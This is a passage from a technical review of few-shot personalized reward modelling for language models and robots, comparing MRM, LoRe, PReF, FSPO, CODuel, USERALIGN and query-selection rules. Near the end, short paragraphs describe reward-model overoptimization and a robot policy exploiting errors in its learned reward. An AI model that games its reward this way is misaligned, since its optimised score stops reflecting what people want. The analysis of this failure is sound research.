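The inner loop starts every user at the same weights *w*₀ and takes one gradient step on that user's support set:

$$w_i = w_0 - \alpha \nabla_{w} L_i^{\text{support}}(w_0, \phi)$$

The parameters φ of the base rewards stay fixed during this step. The outer loop measures the loss of the adapted weights on the query set and uses it to update both the starting weights and the base rewards:

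$$(w_0, \phi) \leftarrow (w_0, \phi) - \beta \nabla_{(w_0, \phi)} \sum_i L_i^{\text{query}}(w_i, \phi)$$

The full method also gives more influence to users whose query loss stays high. For a new user, only the inner step remains.

Cai and colleagues used two base rewards and put a tenth of each seen user's training comparisons in the support set. A Reddit TLDR worker with 100 comparisons therefore has 10 for the inner step and 90 to evaluate the result. PRISM participants have far fewer, under four training comparisons each in Bose and colleagues' split, so the support set can hardly contain more than one.

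The starting weights act as the prior. In the earlier worked example, three answers drove LoRe's weight on detail all the way to 1 and left none for plain language. MRM takes a single step from *w*₀ instead of searching for the best fit. Starting from equal weights of 0.5, with a step size of 0.1, the same three answers would give 0.68 for detail and 0.34 for plain language. (MRM's weights don't have to add up to one.)

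The experiments used much smaller step sizes, 0.001 for PRISM and 0.005 for Reddit TLDR. At 0.001, the weights in the example would end up at 0.502 and 0.498. According to the paper, both loops also use Adam, whose first step moves each weight by about the step size, however strong the evidence is. Learned base rewards may be much larger than those in the example, and a small change in the weights would then matter more. Still, with these settings, it is unclear how much of MRM's accuracy comes from adapting to the individual user and how much comes from the part that all users share.

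### Feature reuse

Raghu et al. (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, asked much the same question about MAML in general. A MAML starting point could be good because a few gradient steps from it change the whole network to suit the new task, which they call rapid learning. Or the network might already compute features that suit every task, so that only its last layer, the head, has to change, which they call feature reuse.

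*Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* trained an image classifier with MAML on tasks that required it to distinguish five kinds of object after seeing one or five labelled examples of each, then froze some of its layers at test time. With one example of each kind, accuracy was 46.9% when every layer adapted and 46.3% when only the head did. With five examples, the figures were 63.1% and 61.0%. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from features the classifier had learned before test time.

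A simpler algorithm, ANIL (almost no inner loop), takes the earlier layers out of the inner loop during training as well. It roughly matched MAML on images and did at least as well as MAML on three simulated control problems, including one in which a cheetah had to run at a new speed.

ANIL applied to a reward model is essentially MRM. If the last layer of a reward network is linear, the reward is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. Those outputs are the base rewards, and the last layer's weights are the user's weights. If feature reuse also explains Hejna and Sadigh's results, only the 256 last-layer weights of their robot reward model needed to adapt, out of more than 130,000. In that case, the robot method and the low-rank method would differ mainly in how they learn the shared features.

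This is still a conjecture for robots. Raghu and colleagues tested classifiers and policies, not reward models, and adapted their image classifiers to each new task with only ten gradient steps. Hejna and Sadigh adapted their reward models on hundreds of comparisons, usually with up to 40 steps but sometimes more, so the earlier layers could change more. A direct test would be to freeze those layers in a pretrained robot reward model and see whether it still learns new tasks.

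Feature reuse may also be a poor strategy when new tasks are unlike the old ones. *Meta-ticket* (2022) cites results for BOIL, an algorithm that does the opposite of ANIL by adapting the earlier layers and keeping the head fixed. BOIL beat both MAML and ANIL when the new tasks came from a different dataset.

Raghu and colleagues also trained one network on all the tasks at once, without a separate head for each, and measured how useful its features were for new tasks. With five examples per class, accuracy was 34.2%, compared with 61.5% for MAML's features and 43.2% for those of an untrained network. Class numbers are arbitrary, so a picture of a dog can have a different label in each task, and a network with no input identifying the task learns from contradictory labels. A pooled reward model has a milder version of this problem, because users disagree on some pairs but also have a lot in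 common.

### What meta-learning added on PRISM

Cai and colleagues removed one part of MRM at a time. The table shows the results for PRISM's unseen users, with the pooled model added for comparison.

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full MRM | 64.9 |
| Without extra influence for badly served users | 64.5 |
| One network in place of base rewards | 63.8 |
| Without meta-learning | 63.1 |
| Pooled model | 64.2 |

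Without meta-learning, the method fits each user's weights independently, much as LoRe does, and it scores the same as LoRe in the paper's test. That score is 1.1 points below the pooled model's. Meta-learning adds 1.8 points, but 1.1 of those only make up for the loss from fitting weights to a handful of answers, so the net gain from personalization is 0.7 points over the pooled model.

The single-network version is the closest to Hejna and Sadigh's method, since both loops update the whole network. It did worse than the version that adapts two weights, and no better than the pooled model. This is consistent with feature reuse, although there may have been too few answers to fit the extra weights.

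Going from one base reward to two helped slightly, and using more than two brought no clear gain. With a single base reward, a user's weight can only scale all the scores, so every user gets the same ranking unless the weight is negative. Accuracy therefore can't measure any personalization in such a model. If it does almost as well as a model with two, then telling users apart contributes little, and some of MRM's lead over the pooled model may come from other differences in training.

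The ablation omits the simplest check, scoring new users with the starting weights *w*₀ and skipping the inner step. Accuracy rose as unseen users supplied more comparisons, which is some evidence that the step matters.

### MRM against the pooled model

For seen and unseen users together, MRM scores 64.9% on PRISM and the pooled model 64.4%. Both use embeddings from the first version of Skywork-Reward, the frozen reward model that most of the baselines share. (The pooled model's overall score is higher than its scores for seen users, 64.3%, and unseen users, 64.2%. An average of two equal groups can't be, so one of the three figures must be slightly wrong.)

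MRM reaches 65.3% with embeddings from the second version of Skywork-Reward. Cai and colleagues mark only their results with these newer embeddings as statistically significant, but the baselines in that comparison all use the older ones. Even without further training, the newer version is the better reward model, at 60.3% against 59.5%. The significance tests therefore don't establish whether the improvement comes from meta-learning or from better embeddings.

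### Conflicting results for LoRe

LoRe's accuracy on PRISM for all users together is 71.0% in Bose and colleagues' paper and 63.0% in Cai and colleagues' paper. LoRe beats the pooled model by more than eight points in the first paper but does worse than the pooled model in the second. The table gives both papers' results for unseen users, in percent. The Reddit TLDR columns show accuracy with 100 and then 150 comparisons per seen user.

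| Method | PRISM, Bose and colleagues | PRISM, Cai and colleagues | Reddit TLDR, Bose and colleagues | Reddit TLDR, Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model, unchanged | 57.3 | 59.5 | 57.3 / 57.3 | 62.6 / 62.6 |
| Pooled model | 61.0 | 64.2 | 60.0 / 64.3 | 67.8 / 68.2 |
| VPL | 58.2 | 64.0 | 62.1 / 62.7 | 67.7 / 67.9 |
| PAL | 59.0 | 61.4 | 64.9 / 63.8 | 65.9 / 66.7 |
| LoRe | 71.0 | 63.1 | 66.2 / 66.7 | 68.6 / 68.8 |
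| MRM, older embeddings | – | 64.9 | – | 69.0 / 69.5 |
| MRM, newer embeddings | – | 65.2 | – | 69.6 / 69.8 |

As described, the two set-ups are nearly identical. Both studies kept the PRISM participants with at least six dialogues, which left 1,286 people in one and 1,287 in the other. Both divided these people evenly into seen and unseen users, held back half of each person's data for testing, and repeated the experiment with 20 random splits. LoRe's results varied by only about one point between splits, so random variation between splits can't explain a gap of eight points.

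Tuning might explain some of the difference. Bose and colleagues tuned the number of base rewards in LoRe and report their learning rates, while Cai and colleagues don't give their settings for LoRe. But Cai and colleagues can't have tuned it badly in general, because their LoRe was more accurate on Reddit TLDR than Bose and colleagues' was.

The top row of the table suggests that the data or the embeddings differed too. Both groups used that reward model unchanged, yet their scores for it differ by about two points on PRISM and five on Reddit TLDR. They must have used different comparisons, text formatting, or releases of the model. The two papers also report different scores for PAL, as well as for LoRe. For seen users on PRISM, PAL scored 70.8% in one paper and 61.7% in the other.

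Other groups' results bear on the conflict only indirectly. In Lee and colleagues' test of VRF, LoRe did slightly worse than the pooled model on PRISM. Ryan and colleagues, who proposed SynthesizeMe, also compared methods on PRISM but didn't include LoRe. They kept only questions with potential for personalization, and only pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed, which should favour personalized methods. Even so, at 8 billion parameters, the pooled model scored 64.3%, VPL 58.2% and PAL 54.2%. However, the pooled model had the advantage of also training on the data that the filter removed.

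In these three groups' tests, no personalized method beat the pooled model on PRISM by more than about 1.5 points. The 71.0% figure therefore looks like an outlier, though it may still be correct. Cai and colleagues don't comment on the difference, which remains unresolved.

On Reddit TLDR, LoRe beats the pooled model in both papers, but by different amounts. With 100 comparisons per seen user, the gain is 6.2 points in Bose and colleagues' test and 0.8 in Cai and colleagues'. Cai and colleagues' pooled model is also more accurate than Bose and colleagues' LoRe.

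A likely reason is that the first pooled model was poorly fitted. It had to learn 4,096 weights from 2,000 comparisons, so its accuracy could depend heavily on details such as when training stopped. Training on another 1,000 comparisons raised its accuracy by more than four points, while the other group's pooled model gained less than half a point from the same increase. If the first pooled model had overfitted, comparing against it exaggerates the benefit of personalization. MRM with the older embeddings scores 0.4 to 0.7 points higher than LoRe, which puts MRM little more than a point above the pooled model.

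### Meta-learning from synthetic users

MRM had at most 3,000 comparisons on Reddit TLDR from which to learn how people differ, while Hejna and Sadigh had 1.5 million for robot tasks. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar scale for language models by simulating users to produce more than a million synthetic comparisons. They took the idea partly from robotics, where training in many randomly varied simulations can prepare a policy for the real world, and they treat each simulated user as another environment.

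FSPO (few-shot preference optimization) has no inner gradient step. The user's earlier comparisons go into the prompt, ahead of the new question, and the language model adapts by reading them. During training, the comparisons in the prompt are the support set, and a further comparison from the same user is the query set. FSPO also has no separate reward model. Its reward comes from the policy:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

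Here *x* is the whole prompt, including the user's comparisons, π_θ is the model being trained, and π_ref is a copy from before this training. A response has a high reward if training has made it more probable, so the model learns both to predict the user's choices and to write what the user would like. In the main version, the loss pushes the gap between the log ratios of the chosen and rejected responses towards a fixed target, whereas the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss would keep widening the gap.

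Singh and colleagues found that synthetic users need to be both varied and consistent. A short persona, such as a 22-year-old woman in Asia who enjoys local festivals, doesn't determine how she would like to learn digital marketing, so a language model answering for her will choose differently each time. When this happened, they had the language model pick one answer and add a detail to the persona that justified it, so that later answers would agree. This cut the average entropy of the answers from 0.64 to 0.13 nats (a fair coin flip has 0.69). They also regenerated data when users disagreed too much, because meta-learning needs users who have something in common.

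The largest test used 1,500 synthetic users and general questions such as how to plan a trip. A language model, given each user's persona, compared responses with those of the original 3-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Win rate against the original model (%) |
|---|---|
| User's comparisons in the prompt, no further training | 63.2 |
| VPL | 67.3 |
| Preference training with the same type of loss, not personalized | 72.4 |
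| FSPO | 82.6 |
| FSPO, writing a description of the user first | 90.3 |
| Original model, given the user's true persona | 90.9 |

Comparing the first and fourth rows shows the benefit of meta-training most clearly. Both models read a user's comparisons, but only FSPO had learned from other users how to interpret them, and its win rate was almost 20 points higher. The description step added nearly eight points. Singh and colleagues trained this step by rewarding descriptions that were close to the true persona, which only synthetic users have.

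Singh and colleagues then tested the model on 50 people recruited online. Each person first answered some comparisons, which went into the prompt, and then chose between FSPO's response and a baseline's for new questions. The study had 11 questions. FSPO won 68.2% of the time against the original model and 72.3% against a model fine-tuned on varied responses from the synthetic data. They summarise the two results as a 70% win rate in the published version of the paper, which appeared at a 2026 conference.

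These are among the few results in which real people judged responses written for them, and they show that training on synthetic users can carry over to real ones. As with PReF's volunteers, though, it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from personalization. Neither baseline had been through preference training, and a model with preference training but no personalization won 72.4% of the synthetic comparisons. Including that model in the comparison with real users would have helped to separate the two effects.

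## How many comparisons are needed, and which ones to ask

Methods that need few answers from a new user or task have usually learned from many earlier ones. FSPO, for example, adapts to a person from a few comparisons in its prompt, after training on more than a million synthetic comparisons. For the main methods, the table shows the number of new and earlier answers, who gave them, and what the experimenters measured.

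| Method and test | Comparisons from the new task or user | Pretraining data | Who answered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE, Meta-World | 4,000 to 50,000 | None | Computer | Success at the task |
| Hejna and Sadigh, Meta-World | 200 to 2,500 | 1.5 million comparisons from 10 tasks | Computer | Success near 100% on most tasks |
| LoRe, PersonalLLM | 9 | 45,000 comparisons, general reward model | Simulated users | 93.3% of held-out comparisons predicted (most diverse users) |
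| LoRe, Reddit TLDR | 50 | 2,000 or 3,000 comparisons, general reward model | Paid workers | 66.2% or 66.7% predicted |
| MRM, PRISM | About 4 | About 2,500 comparisons, general reward model | Participants | 64.9% predicted |
| Barreto and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 10 | About 61,000 comparisons | Simulated users | About 70% predicted |
| PReF, volunteers | 15 | 84 simulated users' judgements of 100 pairs | 28 volunteers | Personalized response preferred 67% of the time |

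### Why the counts are not on one scale

The "20 times less feedback" figure for robots can't be compared directly with the "10 answers" figure for chatbots, because the first is a ratio and the second a count. The robot figure is the saving Hejna and Sadigh's method made over PEBBLE's maximum budgets. Shenfeld and colleagues report a similar ratio for chatbots, where PReF needed 25 times less data than training a separate reward model for each user. Both ratios measure the saving over learning each case from scratch.

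The robot needs 20 to 250 times as many answers as PReF because it has more left to learn. PReF's ten answers set a few weights, and its responses come from a language model that already writes well. The answers for the robot have to guide an untrained policy until it can open a drawer.

Pretraining labels belong in the count too, because few-shot adaptation doesn't work without them. If pretraining takes *P* labels and then serves *N* new cases that need *n* answers each, the cost per case is

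$$n + \frac{P}{N}$$

LoRe uses nine answers from each simulated user, plus 45,000 pretraining comparisons. Dividing those comparisons among 1,000 new users brings the total to 54 per user, but with a million users it would stay close to nine. On Reddit TLDR, 20 new workers shared at least 2,000 comparisons, which raises the total from 50 per worker to at least 150. Hejna and Sadigh's six test tasks shared 1.5 million comparisons, or 250,000 per task. A fair count separates these labels from Reddit's, because a simulator produced the former and paid workers the latter. These totals also leave out the general preference data used to train the frozen reward models.

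### What ten answers can reveal

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so ten answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible users or tasks. They reach that limit only if every question splits the remaining possibilities in half and the person never makes a mistake.

Inconsistent answers carry less. If a person picks the better option with probability *p*, each answer carries at most

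$$1 + p \log_2 p + (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

bits. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a one-point gap in reward gives *p* = 73%, or 0.16 bits per answer. Ten such answers carry 1.6 bits, enough to separate about three possibilities. With three-point gaps, *p* is 95% and ten answers can separate about 150.

The number of weights also matters, because a weighted sum with more weights can reproduce more patterns of answers. Ten two-choice questions have 1,024 possible patterns. According to a result Thomas Cover published in 1965, a model with two freely chosen weights can reproduce 20 of them, one with three can reproduce 92, one with six can reproduce 764, and one with ten or more can reproduce all 1,024, barring special coincidences among the questions.

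A two-weight model would fit ten random answers only 2% of the time, so fitting all ten of a user's answers is a real test of the model. A model that adjusts 4,096 weights would fit any ten answers. Even with the six base rewards PReF uses on PRISM, ten answers only loosely constrain the weights, so its penalty on large weights matters.

The form of the model also affects how much it improves with more answers. Shenfeld and colleagues compared three methods on new simulated users in their Attributes dataset.

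| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

VPL started level with PReF but stopped improving after ten answers. Its encoder has to learn in advance how to combine many answers, whereas PReF only refits its weights. The paper labels these figures as win rates in the table's caption but describes them in the text as AUC, a measure of how well the reward model predicts users' choices. It is therefore safer to use them to rank the methods than to judge how much users liked the responses.

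### More people or more answers from each

Data for learning the shared part of the model can come from a few people who answer many questions or from many people who answer a few. Barreto and colleagues derived a bound that separates the two. Let *m* be the number of raters and *n* the number of comparisons from each. For any fixed model, the gap between its average loss on these data and its average loss over the whole population is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

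$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

*V*-within is how much the loss varies across one person's comparisons, averaged over people. *V*-between is how much people's average losses differ. Extra answers from the same raters reduce only the effect of *V*-within, so the experimenter has to recruit more raters to reduce the effect of *V*-between.

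The table shows some values of the bound for δ = 0.05, with *V*-within set to 0.05 and *V*-between to 0.01 for illustration. (Barreto and colleagues scale the loss to lie between 0 and 1.)

| Raters | Comparisons from each | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 0.149 |
| 20 | Unlimited | 0.148 |
| 500 | 4 | 0.021 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.016 |

With 20 raters, as in the Reddit TLDR split, a hundred comparisons from each are almost as good as an unlimited number. Spreading the same 2,000 comparisons over 500 people reduces the bound to one seventh the size.

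The bound is smallest with one comparison per rater, and Barreto and colleagues suggest recruiting as many raters as there are training examples where possible. That advice suits estimating a fixed model's average loss, but learning base rewards also requires data on which preferences occur together in the same rater, such as liking short replies and disliking jokes. With one comparison per rater, the data contain no such pairs, so a personalized model could learn no more than a pooled one. Experimenters therefore need at least a few answers from each rater.

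A second version of the bound applies when training selects the model from a large set. It replaces *g* with a quantity that grows with the logarithm of the set's effective size, so the number of raters needed rises slowly as the model becomes more flexible. In Barreto and colleagues' simulations, accuracy on new users rose with the number of raters.

The same mathematics would apply if each "rater" were a robot task drawn at random. In that case, Hejna and Sadigh may have used far more comparisons than they needed, with 6,000 for each of 250 task variations, and more varied tasks might have helped more. They didn't test this trade-off.

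### Learning about the population while serving it

LoRe and PReF learn how people differ before serving any new user. CODuel, the method in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026), instead starts without any preference data and learns from each user it serves.

In CODuel's tutoring benchmark, 350 simulated students arrive one after another, each with 24 questions. For each question, the system shows answers in two of six teaching styles, such as a rigorous proof or a worked example, and the student picks one. CODuel describes each student with seven weights. Six measure how much the student likes each style, and the seventh measures how closely the student's choices follow an automatic rating of which style suits the question. After each session, CODuel refits a distribution of these weights to all the students so far.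 It uses that distribution as the starting point for the next student only while doing so has predicted past students' choices better than starting afresh.

Puech and colleagues measure regret, which is how far both displayed answers fall short of the student's best option. A question that shows two poor answers therefore adds regret, even if it teaches the system a lot. Some regret is unavoidable because every method must show two different styles, so they subtract it. Compared with choosing pairs at random, CODuel removed 44% to 48% of the remaining regret in three groups of new students. The same learner without information from earlier students removed 27% to 30%.

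CODuel's advantage over the separate learner grew as more students arrived. Its regret was 14% to 16% lower over the first quarter of the students and 27% to 31% lower over the last quarter. The run used 8,400 comparisons, each from a student the system was serving at the time.

CODuel mainly has to learn how widely students vary around the average. In a test on the students used for development, a single Gaussian with a learned spread did as well as a mixture of Gaussians. Assuming that all students were close to a single type raised regret by 9% to 30% in the three new groups.

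All the students were language models playing short written profiles. On 204 comparisons, the simulated choices matched those of two of the paper's authors 74% and 73% of the time, while the two authors agreed with each other 69.6% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the simulated choices are plausible for the profiles, but real students may vary in other ways. Puech and colleagues also do not prove a bound on CODuel's regret.

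### Rules for choosing the next question

If each answer carries so little information, it seems worth choosing questions carefully. The most obvious rule, picking the pair whose outcome is hardest to predict, fails badly because it can select two identical clips. Each has a predicted probability of exactly 50% of being preferred, and we learn nothing from the answer.

Hejna and Sadigh ask people to compare the pairs of clips on which copies of the robot's reward model disagree most. Each copy predicts the probability that a person will prefer the first clip, and the standard deviation of these predictions measures the disagreement. If three copies predict 90%, 50% and 10%, the standard deviation is 0.33. If the clips are identical, all three predict 50%, so the standard deviation is zero and the method doesn't select that pair.

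Poddar and colleagues use information gain for VPL, which measures how much an answer should reduce uncertainty about the latent user variable *z*:

$$\text{gain} = H\left(\mathbb{E}_z\left[P(A \succ B \mid z)\right]\right) - \mathbb{E}_z\left[H\left(P(A \succ B \mid z)\right)\right]$$

*H* is the entropy of the answer in bits. The first term is high when the model can't predict the answer, and the second is low when the model could predict it if it knew the user. Suppose there are two equally likely types of user, and one picks A with probability 90% and the other with probability 10%. If the model doesn't know the user's type, it gives A a probability of 50%, which has an entropy of one bit. For either type the entropy is 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits. This rule roughly halved the number of questions in the tidying task.

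PReF has a weighted sum instead of a latent distribution, so it can measure uncertainty with a matrix that records what earlier answers have revealed:

$$H_t = \sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\, \Delta_s \Delta_s^\top + \beta I$$

Here Δₛ is the difference between the two responses' base rewards in question *s*, and *p*ₛ is the predicted probability that the user picks the first response. The number β sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. The next question should have the largest value of

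$$\Delta^\top H_t^{-1} \Delta$$

Suppose a user has answered two questions in which the responses differed by two points in detail and were equal in plain language. If the model gave each response a 50% chance of being preferred and β is 1, each question adds 0.25 × 4 = 1 to the matrix entry for detail. The matrix then has 3 for detail and 1 for plain language. A third question of the same kind scores 4/3, while one whose responses differ by two points in plain language instead scores 4. PReF would therefore select the question about plain language next.

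Shenfeld and colleagues generate each question rather than picking it from a list. They compute the direction in which the user's weights are most uncertain, then steer a language model to write one response that scores high in that direction and another that scores low. In simulation, 15 questions generated this way did as well as more than 40 random ones.

Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026) use essentially the same matrix, which statisticians call Fisher information, in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*. They prove that, under mild conditions, the expected squared error of the fitted weights is at most a constant times the inverse of this matrix, so questions that make the matrix larger lower the upper bound on the error.

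Schacht and colleagues' method plans all its questions before the user answers any. The user's weights are unknown at that stage, so the method treats every option as equally likely to win. The options are images, and an image generator has far too many possible prompts to search, so the method optimises a small set of policies that write the prompts. It chooses policies whose images are informative when compared with each other. They report that this needs fewer answers than asking random questions. Planning in advance is convenient when computation between questions is slow, but later questions can't be adapted to what is learned about the user from the first answers.

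Some studies find that choosing questions helps less. Hejna and Sadigh write that earlier selection methods did not need significantly less data than random questions in practice, so they focused on pretraining. CODuel includes a rule that accepts a worse pair of answers now if the student's choice between them should improve later answers. This rule lowered regret by only 0.5% on the students used for development, which was within the noise. Showing students the two styles they would probably like best was informative enough without it.

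### Questions that people can't answer

Hejna and Sadigh found that when people answered the questions instead of a computer, the most informative questions often showed two clips that looked identical. The selection rules don't account for this because they estimate how reliable an answer will be from the difference in reward alone. Two copies of a reward model can make very different predictions about clips in which the gripper's path differs by a centimetre. A person can only guess the answer to such a question, although a computer with the true reward can answer it exactly.

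Hejna and Sadigh let the user skip these questions, and their pretrained prior helped by making the clips easier to tell apart.

Comparisons are easier to tailor for language models than for robots. PReF can generate a pair of responses that differ in a particular way, while Hejna and Sadigh's method can only use clips of what the robot has already done.

*Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out another drawback of choosing questions by information gain. The rule picks behaviours whose predicted rewards are nearly equal, so that the answer is hard to predict, and whose features are far apart, so that the person can choose reliably. Once the robot has a good estimate of what the person wants, these behaviours differ mainly in ways the person doesn't care about, and their rewards are close to zero. The person therefore keeps seeing mediocre behaviour even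 as the robot's estimate improves.

### CMA-ES-IG

Dennler and colleagues instead build on CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), a search algorithm that needs only rankings. CMA-ES draws several behaviours from a Gaussian distribution over their features and moves the distribution towards those the user ranks highly. The options therefore improve from one round to the next, but they tend to be alike and hard to rank. Their version, CMA-ES-IG, draws many behaviours, groups them into one cluster for each option the user will see, and shows the behaviour at the centre of each cluster.

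In simulation, each user gave 30 rankings of four behaviours each. With four preference weights to learn, information gain recovered them best, with an average cosine similarity to the true weights of 0.93, against 0.88 for CMA-ES-IG. With 32 weights, CMA-ES-IG did better, at 0.52 against 0.37. It also took five milliseconds to choose a question with 32 weights, while information gain took about six seconds. The number of rankings isn't comparable with a number of pairwise comparisons, because a ranking of four behaviours can carry up to 4.6 bits and a pairwise comparison at most one.

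Dennler and colleagues conclude that CMA-ES-IG was at most 0.03 less accurate than the other methods on four simulated robot tasks with four weights each. But their figures show a larger gap on one task, choosing a robot's voice, where average similarity was 0.80 for CMA-ES-IG and 0.85 for information gain.

Fourteen people, aged 19 to 32, then taught two real robots by ranking three behaviours at a time. A JACO arm handed over a marker, a cup or a spoon, and a small table-top robot called Blossom made gestures to express happiness, sadness or anger. The features came from networks trained on 1,000 to 1,500 sampled movements without preference labels, so the prior covered how the robots can move but not what people like.

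| Method | Robot seemed to adapt (0 to 8) | Ease of use (0 to 8) | Average rank (2 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.18 | 5.50 | 1.48 |
| CMA-ES | 4.69 | 4.87 | 0.89 |
| Information gain | 4.48 | 5.13 | 0.63 |

People liked information gain least, although it was the most accurate method in the simulations with few weights. They found it about as easy to use as CMA-ES-IG, so the likely reason is that the behaviours they were comparing didn't improve.

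This is one of the few robot experiments in which people taught their own preferences instead of a goal set by the experimenters, so there was no true reward to check the results against. The study measured how the teaching felt, not how many rankings each method needed to reach a given accuracy. Because the participants were 14 university students, the study is better evidence about the order of the methods than about the size of the differences.

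### USERALIGN

Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, ran a much larger study with 960 participants. Their method, USERALIGN, uses no preference data from earlier users. For a single question, such as what to cook for dinner, it generates a pool of 20 texts or 40 images and has the user compare pairs of them until it can choose one.

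USERALIGN represents each candidate by an embedding from a general pretrained model, with 64 numbers for a text and 512 for an image, and the user by a list of weights of the same length. It keeps a set of weights that are consistent with the answers so far. Each round has three steps:

1. Find the candidate that is best according to the most probable weights.
2. Find the rival that could beat it by the most under any weights still in the set, and ask the user to compare the two.
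3. Stop once no rival could win by more than a chosen margin.

In the version with a mathematical guarantee, the set of possible weights shrinks slowly because any answer might be a mistake. The upper limit on the number of comparisons grows with the number of weights and roughly with the square of the number of candidates. For practical use, Pădurean and colleagues treat every answer as correct and discard all weights that disagree with it. They argue that people's wishes are clear and stable during a short session about one question. This method is much faster, but one mistaken answer can eliminate the user's true preferences for the rest of the session.

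Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Half played a persona described to them, and half chose for themselves. At the end, each participant compared the method's picks with the default response from GPT-4o or an image model. The table shows how often people who chose for themselves preferred the method's pick.

| Method | Food, 5 questions | Food, 10 questions | Images, 10 questions | Images, 20 questions |
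|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random candidate, no questions | 43.8% | 43.8% | 42.3% | 42.3% |
| Random questions | 73.3% | 76.7% | 78.3% | 79.2% |
| USERALIGN | 79.2% | 85.8% | 79.8% | 82.4% |

Most of the gain comes from asking the user any questions at all. Choosing the questions instead of asking random ones added 1.5 to 9 points, with standard errors of three to four points on each figure. The results still fit the simulations of VPL. In both domains, with or without a persona, USERALIGN needed half as many answers to do at least as well as random questions.

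By Cover's count, ten answers put no real constraint on 64 weights. USERALIGN can still succeed because it only has to pick one of 20 candidates, which takes 4.3 bits. Similar dishes also have similar embeddings, so rejecting one gives evidence about the others. The VPL experiments were easy for a related reason, since they involved only a few known types of user. The number of answers a method needs depends on how many different decisions it has to tell apart, so it can be much smaller than the number of weights suggests.

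USERALIGN learns what a user wants from one request, such as what to have for dinner tonight, and starts again with the next, so its problem is closer to learning a robot's new task than a user's lasting taste. Participants had probably seen and chosen the winning response earlier in the session, which would have made them more likely to choose it again. The win rates therefore can't be compared with PReF's 67%, which was measured on new prompts after the comparisons had ended.

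### Why a robot has to keep asking

Hejna and Sadigh's robot pauses throughout training so that people can compare new clips, because the early clips don't show every state it will later reach. Before the arm has touched a drawer's handle, for example, none of the clips show the drawer moving. The reward model therefore can't learn from comparisons how much better an open drawer is than a half-open one, and has only its prior for scoring those states.

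The policy makes the problem worse because it is trained to maximize the reward model's score. If the model wrongly gives a high score to pushing against the front of the drawer, the policy will learn to push. The next questions then include clips of pushing, which the user can reject, so later answers correct the errors that the policy has learned to exploit.

Whether a robot needs new answers depends on how its policy learns. VPL trains its robot policies on stored trajectories, and Dennler and colleagues' robots select from movements sampled in advance. Neither system reaches states that were missing when the reward model was fitted, so one short round of questions can be enough.

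Whether a chatbot has to keep asking for comparisons also depends on how its developers use the reward. The mildest use is to generate *n* responses and keep the one with the highest score. This makes any response at most *n* times as likely as before, so it never produces one that the language model could not already have written. In Barreto and colleagues' selection test, the 40 candidates came from two newer models whose responses were not in the training data, yet the adapted reward model kept its advantage over the pooled one.

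Training a language model on the reward goes further, because the model can learn to give responses that were once very improbable. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this for ordinary reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated a large reward model's scores as the true reward and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they trained a language model to raise a smaller model's score, the large model's score first rose and then fell. A personalized reward model should be vulnerable to the same failure, although the personalization experiments above don't train for long enough on one user's reward to show it.

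If a low-rank reward model scores unfamiliar responses wrongly for a user, the extra comparisons needed to correct it might not all have to come from that user. The error can be in a base reward or in the user's weights. Anyone's comparisons can help correct a base reward, and only the weights need more answers from the user. When a robot is learning a new task, the questions can't be shared out this way, because only somebody who knows the goal can answer them.

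### Whether a more accurate reward model gives better responses

The clearest evidence that a model that predicts choices better also selects better responses comes from Barreto and colleagues' selection test, where the same model did better at both. Exact formulas define the simulated users' preferences, so the result doesn't depend on another language model's judgement.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with the pooled model on preference prediction and response quality. With fewer than ten answers, PReF's AUC was 10% to 15% higher across the two datasets. Its win rate was about 10% higher on PRISM and more than 25% higher on Attributes, although the gains in prediction were similar. The difference may come partly from how they produced the responses. On Attributes they selected among several responses from a GPT-4 model, and on PRISM they steered a smaller model as it generated text.

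Accuracy is also an imperfect guide for a more general reason. Held-out comparisons cover good and bad responses alike, while selection depends only on which response the model ranks first. Suppose two reward models each rank 40 candidates, and both perfectly separate the better half from the worse half. The first orders the worse half correctly but the better half at random, so on average it selects the tenth or eleventh best response. The second orders the better half correctly but the worse half at random, so it always selects the best response. Both models get 88% of all pairs right.

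## What happens when the new task or user is unlike the earlier ones

A method that adapts from a few answers relies on earlier tasks or users for whatever those answers don't cover. This reduces the number of questions needed when the new case resembles the earlier ones, but when it doesn't, some of the new answers are needed to correct the model's first guess.

An example with a single number shows how large this cost can be. Suppose the number measures how much a user likes long replies, with negative values for people who prefer short ones. Earlier users averaged +1, and a new user's true value is −1. Treat each answer as a reading of that value, with a random error of variance 1. (A real comparison gives less information than this.) If the prior is a Gaussian with mean +1 and variance *v*, the best estimate after *n* answers is a weighted average of the prior's mean and the readings.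 For this user, its expected value is

$$\frac{1/v - n}{1/v + n}$$

A prior with variance *v* has as much weight as 1/*v* answers. The expected estimate therefore gets the right sign only after more than four answers when the variance is 0.25, and only after more than 20 when it is 0.05.

| Answers | Expected estimate, prior variance 0.25 | Expected estimate, prior variance 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
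| 4 | 0 | 0.67 |
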